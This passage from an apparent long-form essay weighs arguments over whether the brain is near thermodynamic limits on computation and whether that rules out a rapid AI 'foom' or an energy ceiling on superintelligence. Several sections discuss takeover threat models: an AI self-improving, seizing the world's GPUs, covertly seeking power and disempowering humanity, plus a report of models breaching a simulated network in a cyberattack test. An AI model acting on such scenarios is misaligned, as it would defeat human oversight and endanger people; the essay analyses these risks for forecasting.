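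The last part is the synapses. Cannell treats a synapse as a device that multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength, as a connection in an artificial neural network does. The synapse is analogue, so its output depends on how many charged particles cross it. At the brain's low voltage, about 70 millivolts, each particle is unreliable, and a count of N particles varies by about √N, so the synapse can distinguish only about √N levels. 8-bit precision needs 256 levels, so N has to be about 256², or 65,536, which Cannell rounds to 100,000. Each particle takes just under 0.1 eV, so one multiplication takes at least about 6,000 eV, and the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second take between 0.1 and 1 watt.

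Wiring and synapses together need 0.2 to 2 watts. Cannell puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts, lower than the usual figure, and concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

The minimum depends heavily on the 8-bit assumption, because each extra bit of precision needs four times as many particles. Cannell cites measurements that put the average precision of synapses in the hippocampus at around 5 bits. A 5-bit multiplication needs only about 1,000 particles, which lowers the minimum 64-fold. He answers that synapses vary in precision and that the most precise ones dominate the total. He also notes that his figure of 100,000 particles matches estimates of how many ions cross the membrane when a synapse passes on a signal. That match is evidence about how synapses work, but not about whether a different device could do the same job with fewer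 ions.

The phrase "for its size" also matters because a smaller brain would have shorter wires and waste less energy, so Cannell has to explain why evolution didn't shrink it. He says a smaller brain would overheat, and calculates that one a tenth as wide, with the same power and no active cooling, would reach about 1,180 kelvin. A critic replied that Cannell had used the formula for an object that cools only by radiating, whereas blood cools the brain and fans or liquids cool chips. Cannell said that he had meant the formula only as a starting point, and that blood can carry less heat out of a smaller volume.

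### The rebuttal

In April 2023 a pseudonymous contributor to the web forum LessWrong, where most of this dispute took place, challenged all three parts. DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, made these objections:

- **Switching.** A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier around it, but the machine doesn't have to turn that energy into heat when it erases the bit. Cannell had cited Michael Frank, the reversible-computing researcher now at Vaire. DaemonicSigil replied that Frank's equation assumes a machine that throws the whole bit energy away, and that Frank says later in the same paper that some of it can be recovered.
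- **Synapses.** Nothing in physics requires the multiplication to be analogue. A digital device that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and then discards them erases 16 bits. At 0.02 eV each, the minimum is 0.32 eV, compared with about 6,000 eV for Cannell's synapse.
- **Wiring.** Moving a bit has no thermodynamic minimum, because moving is not erasing. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance for free, and whoever launched it could in principle recover the launch energy by slowing it down at the other end.

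The figure of 0.32 eV is too low for ordinary logic gates, for the same reason that Forethought's 10 erasures per operation was. If we scale up the 4-bit multiplier described earlier, an 8-bit one would discard roughly 120 bits, which raises the minimum to about 2 eV. That is still thousands of times less than 6,000 eV.

DaemonicSigil also objected to Cannell describing his result as a thermodynamic limit. Such a limit applies to every possible device, whereas Cannell's depends on engineering judgements, for example that superconducting wires are impractical and that optical ones are too bulky to use inside a chip. Even if those judgements are right, the limit on computers would be one of engineering, and the brain would still be far from the thermodynamic limit.

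Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers, the kind people know how to build, and that these do turn all of the bit energy into heat. He considers reversible computing too speculative to matter for forecasts. When another commenter said it was misleading to leave out the restriction to conventional computers, Cannell agreed that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation".

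This concession settles much of the argument, but Cannell did not think it made Yudkowsky right. Yudkowsky had blamed the inefficiency on pumping ions and had compared the brain with an enzyme. Cannell took this to mean that Yudkowsky thought the brain was inefficient even by the standards of ordinary irreversible machinery. That reading is reasonable, though Yudkowsky wrote "the thermodynamic limit for its temperature", which most physicists would take to mean Landauer's limit.

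Later that spring, Yudkowsky joined the discussion and asked how a synapse could be within even three orders of magnitude of maximum efficiency when it releases around 10,000 molecules to pass on one signal, lets in thousands of ions, and then has to pump everything back. Cannell replied that a synapse also stores a strength, multiplies by it and updates it, and that doing this in analogue form needs many particles. Yudkowsky said this didn't explain why so much redundancy was necessary. He was right about the thermodynamic limit, because Cannell's explanation covered only analogue devices and he had not shown that the device must be analogue.

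### Can a machine erase a bit both cheaply and reliably?

Much of the later argument was about the first objection. If reliable erasure has to take about 1 eV, or 40 kT, then Cannell's minimum is much closer to a law of physics.

*Time and energy costs to erase a bit* (DaemonicSigil, 2023) tests this with a calculation. It models a bit as a particle that can be in one of several states, each with an adjustable energy. In the standard method, which follows Landauer, a high wall separates two states, and the energy of the "1" state is raised until the particle spills over into "0". Erasing a bit this way took about 20 kT on average, with an error rate of 1 in 10^15.

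The cheaper method uses four states in a row. The particle starts in one of the outer two, and the middle two have such high energy that they act as the wall. Erasing takes two stages:

1. The machine slowly lowers each middle state and raises the outer state next to it, so the particle moves inwards. It can now wander between the two middle states, because no wall separates them.
2. The machine slowly raises one of the middle states, and the particle settles in the other.

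This took about 0.81 kT for the same error rate. It was slow, at about 1,200 times the particle's typical time between jumps, but DaemonicSigil suggested that a computer could compensate with more erasing units.

Under Myrvold's inequality, the dissipation for one starting state can be small only if it is large for the other, which helps explain the gap between the two methods. The standard method uses no energy when the bit is already 0, so it must use a lot when the bit is 1. The four-state method uses the same amount either way, so it can get close to the Landauer limit in both cases.

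Cannell objected that DaemonicSigil's result was an average over many attempts, which doesn't show that one particular bit can be erased reliably. He also argued that moving a wall means moving other particles, which are bits too and require energy of their own. DaemonicSigil replied that only the energy was an average, since the erasure itself failed in just one case in 10^15. DaemonicSigil added that the walls move the same way every time, so moving them creates no new information to erase.

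DaemonicSigil's argument is stronger, and laboratory evidence supports it. In the feedback-trap experiment described earlier, a barrier of 13 kT protected the bit, yet erasing it took only 0.71 kT of work. However, neither the calculation nor the experiment includes the energy used by the control equipment. Frank, whom both sides had cited, commented on the post that his 1 eV figure was for conventional designs that discard the signal energy. He said that better methods exist in theory, but that they take longer and most analyses of them leave out the controls, which can use a substantial amount of energy.

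If Norton is right about thermal noise, Cannell's number could be roughly correct for a different reason. Norton's formula implies that completing a step with 10^15 to 1 odds of success creates about 35k of entropy, close to the 40 kT of heat that Cannell expects. However, one control mechanism might drive many erasures at once, which would reduce the entropy created per erasure.

### Do wires have a minimum loss?

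The tile model of wires held up worst under examination. The pseudonymous nanoelectronics physicist spxtr called it unphysical because signals do not travel along a wire by hopping from one electron to the next, and the electron's wavelength has no special role in how they travel. Cannell could just as well have used the spacing between mobile electrons in copper, about 0.2 nanometres, which would have given an answer five times higher.

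Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with a doctorate in physics, explains the error in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). He considers a wire a tenth of a millimetre long whose voltage rises smoothly over a tenth of a nanosecond. Signals cross the wire so fast that the voltage rises along its whole length together. Landauer's argument requires two possible states to merge into one, but neighbouring tiles of this wire never hold different values, so no states merge and the minimum does not apply.

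Cannell's formula still matches the losses in real chips well. Ege Erdil, who worked on the study of CMOS limits, found the match too close to dismiss, although he also distrusted the model. Byrnes thinks the match is a coincidence. Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, and chips use the same voltage on their wires because that is the easy way to build them. Charging a typical wire to 500 millivolts loses about 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which is at the bottom of Cannell's range.

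A wire by itself could carry a clear signal at about 0.7 millivolts. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so by Byrnes's estimate today's wires use about a million times as much energy as they need to. To save that energy, engineers would need either switches that work at very low voltages or billions of tiny converters to step the voltage up at each transistor. Byrnes believes several designs are sound in principle, but he isn't counting on any of them reaching commercial chips.

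At Erdil's suggestion, spxtr worked out an example using a real cable. A 100-metre rigid coaxial cable that takes in 1 watt of signal at 5 gigahertz loses 0.906 watts as heat. In theory it can carry 160 billion bits per second, so it loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times less than the bottom of Cannell's range. Cannell replied that actual coaxial equipment uses 1 to 5 femtojoules, and that such cables are far too thick to fit inside a chip. Both points are fair, but even 5 femtojoules is below his minimum. He later said he regretted calling the wire energy "fundamental" and had meant a trade-off between energy and space for the smallest possible wires.

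A figure in Cannell's notes also counts against the tiles. He cites an estimate by Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, that an impulse uses about 5 × 10^-15 joules to travel a millimetre along an insulated nerve fibre, or 0.03 eV per nanometre. That is about a third of Cannell's lowest value. If every nanometre were a separate bit with so little energy, his error formula implies that noise would flip nearly one bit in three, and no signal would survive the millimetre.

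The cable example came from a prize contest. In April 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had given a talk on Cannell's ideas and found them persuasive, offered $250 to anyone who would check the technical claims. He announced the results that July in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). Erdil, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Byrnes each won $150, some of it from Cannell himself. Gietelink Oldenziel, who describes himself as a layman on the subject, judged the entries on whether they added substantial new arguments, not on who was right. By the end he was "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was probably invalid.

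### Which limit the brain is close to

Yudkowsky's and Cannell's figures are compatible if each is compared with the right limit. If the brain uses 20 watts to perform 10^15 synaptic operations per second, the top of Cannell's range, each operation uses about 125,000 eV.

| Minimum for one operation | Energy | The brain uses |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit digital, 16 bits erased at the Landauer limit (DaemonicSigil) | 0.32 eV | 400,000 times as much |
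| 8-bit digital, ordinary logic gates at the Landauer limit | about 2 eV | 60,000 times |
| 5-bit analogue, noisy particles | about 90 eV | 1,300 times |
| 8-bit digital, CMOS ceiling (Ho and colleagues) | about 5,300 eV | 24 times |
| 8-bit analogue, noisy particles (Cannell) | about 6,000 eV | 20 times |

The first row is close to Yudkowsky's figure of half a million, so he is about right when the comparison is with the Landauer limit. The physicists Carlsmith interviewed would probably not have been surprised by his figure. Cannell was wrong to say that Yudkowsky did not understand the limit.

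Cannell's narrower claim is better supported than his derivation of it. Ho and colleagues used a quite different method, and their ceiling for ordinary chips is within about 15% of Cannell's figure for a synapse. Agreement this close is partly luck, because their estimate is uncertain by a factor of five either way. Still, it suggests that no conventional chip will beat the brain by more than one or two orders of magnitude in energy per operation. The brain may compare even better with chips in practice, because it stores each synapse's strength where it is used, while the CMOS ceiling excludes the energy needed to fetch numbers from external memory. But if the brain performs only 10^14 operations per second, every gap in the table is ten times wider.

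Part of the confusion comes from the word "irreversible", which Cannell uses for machines that turn all the energy of a bit into heat. In thermodynamics, as Wolpert explained to Carlsmith, discarding information and wasting energy are separate, and a machine can erase a bit while wasting almost no energy beyond the Landauer minimum. Cannell's choice between conventional computers and exotic reversible ones therefore leaves out a third kind, which discards information as ordinary chips do but recovers most of the energy. No such computer exists, so his limit is a practical one.

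All of these comparisons assume that a synaptic operation is worth about as much as a multiplication in a chip. A commenter on the *Award Ceremony* post objected that a chip's FLOP/s rating measures how many calculations it can do for a user each second, taking in pairs of numbers and returning the results, whereas a count of synaptic operations measures only activity inside the brain. Even if every synapse were as efficient as physics allows, some other arrangement of parts might think equally well with far fewer operations.

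## Would an efficient brain rule out a rapid rise to superintelligence?

Suppose Cannell is right that no practical computer will beat the brain by much in energy per operation. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he concludes that an AI is very unlikely to go from human level to vast superiority in a few days. His reasoning has three steps:

1. The brain is close to the best that practical hardware can do with its energy.
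2. Its way of learning is also close to the best available. Evolution arrived at similar designs in several separate lineages, and AI researchers arrived at them again with neural networks.
3. An AI that matches the brain has therefore used up most of the room for improvement, so rewriting its own code cannot make it vastly more capable on the same hardware.

Physics supports only the first step of the argument. The second step is a claim about software, and the conclusion depends on it, because hardware at its physical limit could still run much better programs.

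### The scenario Cannell rejects

Cannell argues against one scenario that he attributes to Yudkowsky and calls "foom". In this scenario, a team builds an AI slightly more capable than a person. The AI rewrites its own code, becomes orders of magnitude more efficient, invents advanced nanotechnology and kills everyone, all within days or hours. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a follow-up from the same week, he explains that this version matters most because people would get only one try and could not learn from failures. He calls the scenario possible but unlikely.

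He accepts many of the other risks. He expects AIs to become much smarter than people, mainly because they will run faster, using far more power, and he agrees that AI is the dominant risk to humanity. He puts the probability of doom at perhaps 5% to 10%, and thinks Yudkowsky's estimate is above 50%. If AI causes human extinction, he thinks it will probably be by slowly outcompeting people economically, until they can no longer afford what they need to stay alive. He also expects AIs that seek power to do it covertly.

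When a commenter said that even a small chance of catastrophe would justify the same precautions, Cannell agreed that the gap between his estimate and Yudkowsky's "doesn't obviously cash out into major policy differences".

### A brain the size of a factory

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that even on Cannell's assumptions a superintelligence could "just make a brain the size of a factory". Data centres can keep growing because, unlike human brains, they don't have to fit inside skulls. Habryka thought a single power plant's output would probably be enough to disempower humanity. Another user, Vaniver, compared brains with birds, which may use less energy per mile than jets but are slower and don't carry passengers.

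Cannell answered that nobody could get enough chips. A typical power plant produces about 1 gigawatt, enough for roughly a million GPUs, but he said that NVIDIA was making fewer than 100,000 high-end GPUs a year and that the data centre would cost over $100 billion. He also thought that even 100,000 copies of the model trained there would not easily overpower humanity.

The supply problem has since eased a great deal. Cannell assumed that each GPU could perform about 10^15 operations per second, which gives 10^21 for his million GPUs. The 100-megawatt Rubin data centre described earlier would reach 1.6 × 10^20 at 16-bit precision. Ten such data centres would exceed Cannell's total with only 400,000 chips, using 1 gigawatt. A shortage of chips can rule out a takeover within days, but it is a poor reason to expect safety over several years.

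Cannell also estimated the energy needed, assuming that a superintelligence needs the thinking power of 10 billion people. At 10 GPUs and 10 kilowatts per person, it would need 100 billion GPUs and 100 terawatts, several times humanity's present energy use. A commenter thought that 10 billion people was at least five orders of magnitude too many. A reduction of that size would bring the requirement down to a million GPUs and 1 gigawatt, the output of Habryka's single power plant. Cannell explained that his figure was for inventing a completely new way to make computers, and conceded that taking over the world would probably require less.

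Another objection to the factory-sized brain is that bigger models give diminishing returns. Under the scaling rule AI developers used at the time, a larger model needs proportionally more training data, so the computation needed to train it grows with the square of its size. One commenter assumed that a human-level AI would take 10^28 FLOP to train. A model 10,000 times larger would then take 10^36 FLOP, far more than all the computing humanity has ever done.

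This is a good argument against a single enormous model trained soon. However, a factory could run many copies of a smaller model, and copying a trained model takes almost no computation. In reply to a similar point, Cannell said that running the models was also expensive, and that a human-level AI would probably have to keep learning. When someone accused him of assuming diminishing returns, he said he had assumed only two points, one for a human and one for a superintelligence, and no particular curve between them.

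### What the electricity costs

An AI that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain could still compete with skilled workers on cost. Suppose an AI with a skilled worker's abilities runs on a server that draws 20 kilowatts. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs $2 an hour. At 2023 prices, the chips would add about $20 an hour if their cost were spread over five years. Many skilled workers cost their employers more than the total of $22 an hour, and the server can work day and night.

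The comparison also favors the brain, because people need energy for more than thinking. One of Cannell's commenters estimated that the US food system uses about 500 gigawatts. That is about 1.5 kilowatts per person, or 75 times what the brain uses.

Cannell agreed that energy was not an especially tight constraint on early human-level AI, but thought it would be for superintelligence, and that electricity would become a larger share of the cost as chips stopped shrinking. He has a point about large numbers, since a million of these servers would need 20 gigawatts. But this limits how many such AIs can run at once, and companies would have plenty of time to notice how useful the first few thousand were.

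### Software, hardware and scale

In his follow-up, Cannell defines an AI's intelligence as the mutual information between the actions it could take now and the future states of the world, meaning how many bits knowing one tells you about the other. An AI that can steer events has a high score, and one whose choices make no difference scores zero. He then says that its intelligence is limited by something like the smaller of two products:

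- intelligence per FLOP × FLOP per joule × joules available
- intelligence per FLOP × FLOP per dollar × dollars available

An efficient brain suggests a limit on FLOP per joule, and perhaps indirectly on FLOP per dollar, but not on how many joules or dollars an AI can obtain. Even if chips never improved again, software ten times more efficient and budgets ten times larger would together raise effective compute 100-fold.

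Habryka made the same point without the formula. He argued that better hardware is only one of many ways to make AIs much smarter than people, and that AI becomes dangerous if any one of them works. Cannell replied that he was attacking a specific story and needed to refute only its weakest step. Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different questions. Cannell would have to rule out every route to show that AI is safe. His claim that AI will not take over within a week requires only that every route be slow, and he tries to show this for all three.

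Cannell points out that new chips take months or years to produce. Yudkowsky's faster alternative is nanotechnology, which Cannell considers unrealistic.

He imagines an AI that has seized all the world's high-end GPUs, which he put at under a million. Together they could perform about 10^26 FLOP a day. He estimates that training a human-level AI takes 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, and that each further level of capability takes ten times as much. If human-level training takes 10^26 FLOP, the first level above human would take ten days. If it takes 10^24, he says the AI might climb three levels in a week, though his own figures imply about 11 days, with one day for the first two levels and ten for the third. A real AI would be slower still, because he thought only about a tenth of the GPUs were available to rent.

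This is Cannell's best argument against foom, and it doesn't rely on thermodynamics. It depends on how many GPUs existed in 2023 and on the assumption that every improvement requires a new training run. The total computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing at a rate of about 16-fold every three years, so the bound is loosening quickly. Cannell anticipated this, but argued that people with better AI would also be harder to overpower.

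He acknowledges that software is the least certain of the three. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* expected software to yield one to three orders of magnitude of improvement before slow hardware changes became necessary, with about two of those orders of magnitude arriving over 6 to 12 months. That is far too slow for foom, but it would leave very little time to find and fix a dangerous flaw.

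Another commenter there complained that the argument proves too much, because it would also show that humans could not have become far more capable than other animals. We have no reason to think that a chimpanzee's neurons are much less efficient than ours, yet humans dominate the planet. Cannell describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain that gets about ten times as much training, roughly threefold from its size and threefold from a longer childhood. He answers that the extra training made language possible, a transition that can happen only once. He may be right, but his case then depends far more on what language did for our ancestors than on the brain's efficiency.

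### Is there a ceiling on intelligence?

Someone could also argue, without relying on details about brains, that there must be a practical limit to how smart anything can get. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *Humanity's Special Power*, the first chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that any such limit is far above the human level.

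One of their reasons is speed, which Yudkowsky also relied on in 2021. A chip can do a billion sequential operations per second, and a neuron about 100. Cannell replies that a large chip doing one operation at a time wastes nearly all of its circuits, which could be doing many thousands of calculations in parallel. His reply explains why very fast serial thinking would be expensive, but it doesn't show that human thinking is near the limit on speed.

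A similar debate took place about computational complexity, the study of how quickly problems get harder as they get bigger. The writer Ramez Naam argued that the difficulty of designing a mind may grow faster than the mind's intelligence. If it grows with the square of that intelligence, an AI twice as smart as its makers could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as smart as them. That mind would be about 70% as smart as the AI that designed it, so self-improvement would stall.

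In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself, which already gives 100%. Naam also holds the amount of computation fixed, whereas an AI could acquire more. And hard problems often have approximate solutions that are easy to find. Finding the shortest route through a large set of cities is very difficult, but researchers have found a tour of 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible length.

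Gwern adds that small advantages build up. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating of about 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, peaked at 2882. Based on these ratings, the program would be expected to score about 94% in single games and win 99.8% of five-game matches. Complexity theory limits both the program and Carlsen, but those limits don't show how lopsided the match would be, and neither does the Landauer limit.

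### What has happened since 2023

Habryka offered Cannell a $1,000 bet, at even odds, that computing performance per dollar would double at least every three years for the next six. They never agreed on terms. Cannell later pointed out that NVIDIA's H100 had gone up in price about as much as in performance. But Epoch AI estimates growth of 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, which doubles performance per dollar in under two years, so Habryka would be winning.

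AI capabilities have also been improving faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they take people, is growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow again once the new training methods took up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

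Progress has not always been steady, either. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, another forum post, estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of about 87 hours, compared with 12 hours for a model released two months earlier. The author converted this estimate from other benchmark scores, so it is only rough.

The most relevant evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Over 11 weeks in 2026, its researchers examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation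 was not the cause, and thought that most of the speed-up by October 2026 came from using AI to do the research.

Better software probably explains much of the gain, and an efficient brain places no limit on software improvements, so progress need not slow down as hardware approaches its limits. A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

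But two years' progress in one year is far slower than foom, and events so far fit the slower rise Cannell expected. He wrote in 2023 that every year without foom was further evidence against it. I am wary of giving those years much weight, because Yudkowsky's scenario starts with an AI that can improve itself, and people still directed the research at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Full self-improvement would be a much better test of both models.

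METR's evidence is also limited to one company and to tasks with clear measures of success, and Anthropic redacted most of the findings that METR considered most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

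The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet overall progress had only doubled. The staff may have overestimated their productivity, or something else may have held the research back, such as waiting for experiments to finish. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it was not confident in this answer, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

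## The claim that superintelligence needs more power than a nation can supply

In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan (2023), two neuroscientists at the NeuroLinx Research Institute in California, argue that a superintelligence running on present-day chips would need far more electricity than any industrialized nation can generate, and is therefore highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. Their figure is almost 80 billion times larger than that of Cannell, who estimated that a superintelligence with the thinking power of 10 billion people would need about 100 terawatts.

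The published version leaves room for superintelligence on new kinds of hardware, perhaps made of large organic molecules, so it does not rule out superintelligence in principle. The preprint's title, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, made the stronger claim.

### The equation

Stiefel and Coggan multiply four numbers:

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

- E_brain is the power a human brain uses, which they put at 12 watts.
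- f is the relative inefficiency of computers, meaning how many times more energy they need than a brain for the same computation. The estimate is 2.7 × 10^13.
- G is the number of people the AI has to match.
- s is the margin by which it has to beat them. They use 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's and people often say that a superintelligence would be to us as we are to apes.

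The calculation gives 9.7 × 10^14 watts for an AI that has to beat only one person, and 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2% of the sun's total output, for one that has to beat all 8 billion people together. The United States had a generating capacity of about 1.2 × 10^12 watts in early 2022, so the lower figure is about 800 times that capacity and the higher one is over 6 trillion times.

The higher figure rests on the odd requirement that an AI duplicate the work of 8 billion brains. Most of that work, such as seeing, walking and following conversations, is the same from brain to brain, and an AI would not have to duplicate all of it to outthink humanity. Stiefel and Coggan acknowledge that the abilities of a group don't add up in a simple way, and they offer the number only as a rough allowance for human cooperation. The one-person figure is the better test of their argument, and nearly all of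 it comes from f.

### Where the inefficiency factor comes from

The factor is based on the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort, since disbanded, to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Stiefel and Coggan derive it in four steps:

1. Simulating 10 million neurons of cortex took 270 kilowatts.
2. A mouse brain has 10 times as many neurons and a human brain 1,000 times as many again. Scaling up by neuron count gives 2.7 gigawatts for a human brain.
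3. They divide this by the brain's 12 watts and print the answer as 9 × 10^8.
4. The computer took more than 8 hours to simulate one second of activity, so it ran about 30,000 times slower than a living brain. Multiplying by 30,000 gives 2.7 × 10^13.

The third step contains an arithmetic error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8, a quarter of the printed number. Correcting it makes f about 6.8 × 10^12 and lowers the power needed to beat one person to 2.4 × 10^14 watts. That is still 200 times US capacity, so the error makes little difference to the conclusion.

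The correction for speed is reasonable, since keeping up with a living brain would take about 30,000 such computers. But the calculation divides by the brain's 12 watts to get f and then multiplies by the same 12 watts in the equation, so they cancel and the brain's efficiency doesn't affect the result. A brain that used a kilowatt would give the same answer. The equation therefore gives the power needed to run the Blue Brain simulation in real time.

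The computer ran that simulation at about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If it kept up this rate for the full 8 hours, a real-time simulation of a human brain would need about 4 × 10^23 FLOP/s. That is about 60 operations for every bit that the Landauer limit would let the brain erase. Most of this arithmetic calculates how currents and chemicals behave in living tissue, where these processes happen without any calculation.

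The computer was also inefficient for its time, at about 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule. Stiefel and Coggan mention another supercomputer, Frontier, whose figures work out to 8 × 10^10 FLOP per joule, about 15 times better. Running the same simulation at Frontier's efficiency would reduce the corrected one-person figure to about 14 times US capacity.

### Does equal intelligence need equal computation?

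Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine could match a brain without copying its structure, but they insist that it would have to do the same amount of computation. They compare this to pulling a cart a given distance, which takes the same work whether a car or an ox pulls it.

The comparison fails because the cart and the road determine the amount of work, but nothing similar determines the number of steps in a calculation. Someone can add the numbers from 1 to 1,000 with 999 additions, or get the same answer by multiplying 1,000 by 1,001 and halving the result. Bennett's result also means that there is no minimum energy that the intermediate steps must use.

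In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss made an earlier version of the argument, estimating that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts and that computers would take about 120 years to match the brain's efficiency. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University, replied in *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) that it is a mistake to assume a person and a machine need the same energy for the same mental task. One of his examples is sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. At 12 watts, the person's brain uses about 43,000 joules in that hour. A 150-watt laptop processor would use 0.015 joules even if it took 100 microseconds, which is nearly 3 million times less. The computer is far more efficient than the brain at this task, so no single value of f can be right for all tasks.

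Stiefel and Coggan would call a sorting program a shortcut. They exclude "very clever program code" and argue that clever algorithms are not robust, flexible or adaptable enough to count as intelligent. They also point out that real neurons are much more complicated than the units in an artificial neural network. The worm *C. elegans* provides some evidence for their view. It has only 302 neurons, and researchers mapped their connections in 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

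This shows that copying a nervous system is hard, but simulating a system can take far more computation than doing the same job directly. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) describes a transistor-level simulation of the 6502, a simple processor found in many early home computers. The simulation ran a thousand times slower than the original, on a computer with a clock about a thousand times faster. The newer computer was vastly better at computing than the 6502, as giving both the same sum would show, but the reasoning behind f implies that it was about a million times worse.

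The power needed also depends on how much detail the simulation includes. Carlsmith reports estimates by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that run from 10^15 FLOP/s, for a model of groups of neurons, to 10^43, for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. At the efficiency of NVIDIA's Rubin chips, the higher figure would take the power of about 16,000 suns, though both models would simulate the same brain with the same intelligence. Stiefel and Coggan treat the processes missing from the Blue Brain simulation, such as changes in the strength of synapses, as reasons to think their estimate is too low. Some of these processes surely matter for thinking, but their presence in the brain doesn't by itself show that a machine needs to calculate them.

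Simplifying can greatly reduce the computation needed, even when the aim is to reproduce neurons. Sandberg cites two models of how a neuron fires, one of which takes about 1,200 FLOP per simulated millisecond and the other 13. Stiefel and Coggan say that a 1,000-fold saving from leaving out biological detail would reduce the problem without solving it. But dividing their one-person figure by 1,000 gives 9.7 × 10^11 watts, which is below US capacity, and correcting the arithmetic lowers it to about a fifth of US capacity. This contradicts their claim that any reasonable assumptions would put the requirement orders of magnitude above what a large industrial nation uses.

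A narrower version of the premise is more plausible. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who advised Carlsmith, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, a machine could not do those tasks with much less computation than the brain. This limit would still apply only to matching the brain's performance, which could take far less computation than simulating its cells.

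### Carlsmith's range in the same equation

Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough to perform any mental task a human brain can. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods besides the Landauer bound. One is to count the signals passing through synapses and assign some computation to each. Another is to take the computation machines need to approximate the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scale it up to the whole brain.

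He compared the project to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough to build a bridge there, but a better design might need far fewer. He found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be required. The Blue Brain figure is about 400 times as high as 10^21 FLOP/s.

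These estimates can replace E_brain × f in the equation. The table uses Rubin's peak efficiency of 1.6 × 10^12 16-bit FLOP per joule and keeps the threefold margin. US capacity is 1.2 terawatts (TW).

| Computation to match one brain | Power to beat one person | Power to beat 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s (bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 19 watts | 0.15 TW |
| 10^15 FLOP/s (more likely than not enough) | 1.9 kilowatts | 15 TW |
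| 10^17 FLOP/s (top of his range) | 190 kilowatts | 1,500 TW |
| 10^21 FLOP/s (under 10% chance of needing more) | 1.9 gigawatts | 15 million TW |
| Stiefel and Coggan, as printed | 970 TW | 7.8 trillion TW |

By Carlsmith's middle estimate, outperforming one person takes less power than a single Rubin chip draws. If the chips run at only a tenth of their peak rate, as is common in practice, it takes 19 kilowatts. Even the power requirement in the 10^21 row would then be 19 gigawatts, less than 2% of US generating capacity.

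The estimate for all of humanity is more defensible. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the power required is still about 12 times US capacity, even if no chips sit idle. However, US power stations could run more than 60 million AIs that each use 19 kilowatts and do three times the computation of a brain, and few people's fears about superintelligence depend on there being more than that.

Carlsmith acknowledges that his numbers are uncertain. His background is in philosophy, neuroscientists disagree on the answer, and the experts willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates. His figures also assume that the right software exists and that memory is not a bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) assumes, like Stiefel and Coggan, that an advanced AI would use as much energy as a brain simulation, and puts the requirement between 10 and 10^11 watts. Sandberg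 had already warned that people can get any answer they like by assuming a number of operations per second for the brain and calculating the energy from it. It is safer to look at how much power existing AI systems use.

### What the AI systems of 2026 use

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. AISI had not planted a route for them to find.

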